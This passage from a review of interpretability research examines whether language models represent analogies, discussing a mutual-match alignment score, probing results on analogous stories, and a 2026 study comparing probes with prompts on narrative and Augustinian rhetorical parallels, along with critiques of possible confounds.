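The beaker and the coffee are each other's best match. The vial's best match is also the coffee, so the vial has no mutual match and the score is 1/2. Raising the similarity of the vial and the ice cube to 0.7 would give a score of 1.

When the models answered correctly, the source was better aligned with the right story than with the wrong one, most clearly in the middle layers. When they answered wrongly, the wrong story had the higher alignment score in most layers. Some individual matches look like real correspondences, such as *water* with *air* and *house* with *lungs* in one pair of stories.

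This is the most direct evidence so far of correspondences inside a pretrained model, but it has several weaknesses. Mutual best matches are one-to-one by definition, so the score can't show that the model enforces that constraint. The score also ignores parallel connectivity. If the beaker and the ice cube were each other's best match, and the vial and the coffee were too, the score would be a perfect 1 even though the mapping reverses the flow. The link between the score and correct answers may also come from the questions. If some correct options use words closer in meaning to those in the source, they would have higher scores and be easier to choose, even if the model never used the matches. An intervention that exchanged the partners of *water* and *house* could test this, but the researchers intervened only in the four-term problems.

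They also trained probes on a model's internal vectors to distinguish analogous stories from distractors. In layers 20 to 30, the probes were right 82.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the distractors were chosen for their shared nouns, a probe could do well by detecting repeated nouns rather than the analogy.

### What probes find and prompts do not

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with prompts on two kinds of parallel. Narrative parallels are stories that illustrate the same proverb with different characters and events. Rhetorical parallels are phrases built on the same pattern, here from Augustine's Latin sermons. In one example, satiety thirsts, strength weakens, health is wounded and life dies.

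The task was to rank candidates by how well they paralleled a given story or phrase. The table shows mean average precision, which is 1 if every correct candidate ranks above every incorrect one:

| Method | Rhetorical | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B, probe | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 1B, prompt | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompt | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt | 0.91 | 0.82 |

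McGovern and colleagues interpret the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 as knowledge that the small model has but can't use when prompted. Their own control suggests the simpler explanation that the probe may have detected closeness in the text rather than a shared pattern. Parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and ranking candidates by distance alone scored 0.98, better than the probe. The probe's vectors came from whole sermons, so they could reflect which phrases were neighbours, whereas the prompts presented the candidates in random order to remove such clues.

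For stories, probing revealed little more than prompting did. Cosine similarity between the stories' vectors already scored 0.32, and training a probe added only 0.03. When prompted to compare a correct story with an incorrect one, the Llama models did no better than guessing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recognised many of the same analogies, but both are closed models, so the researchers could not probe their internal states.
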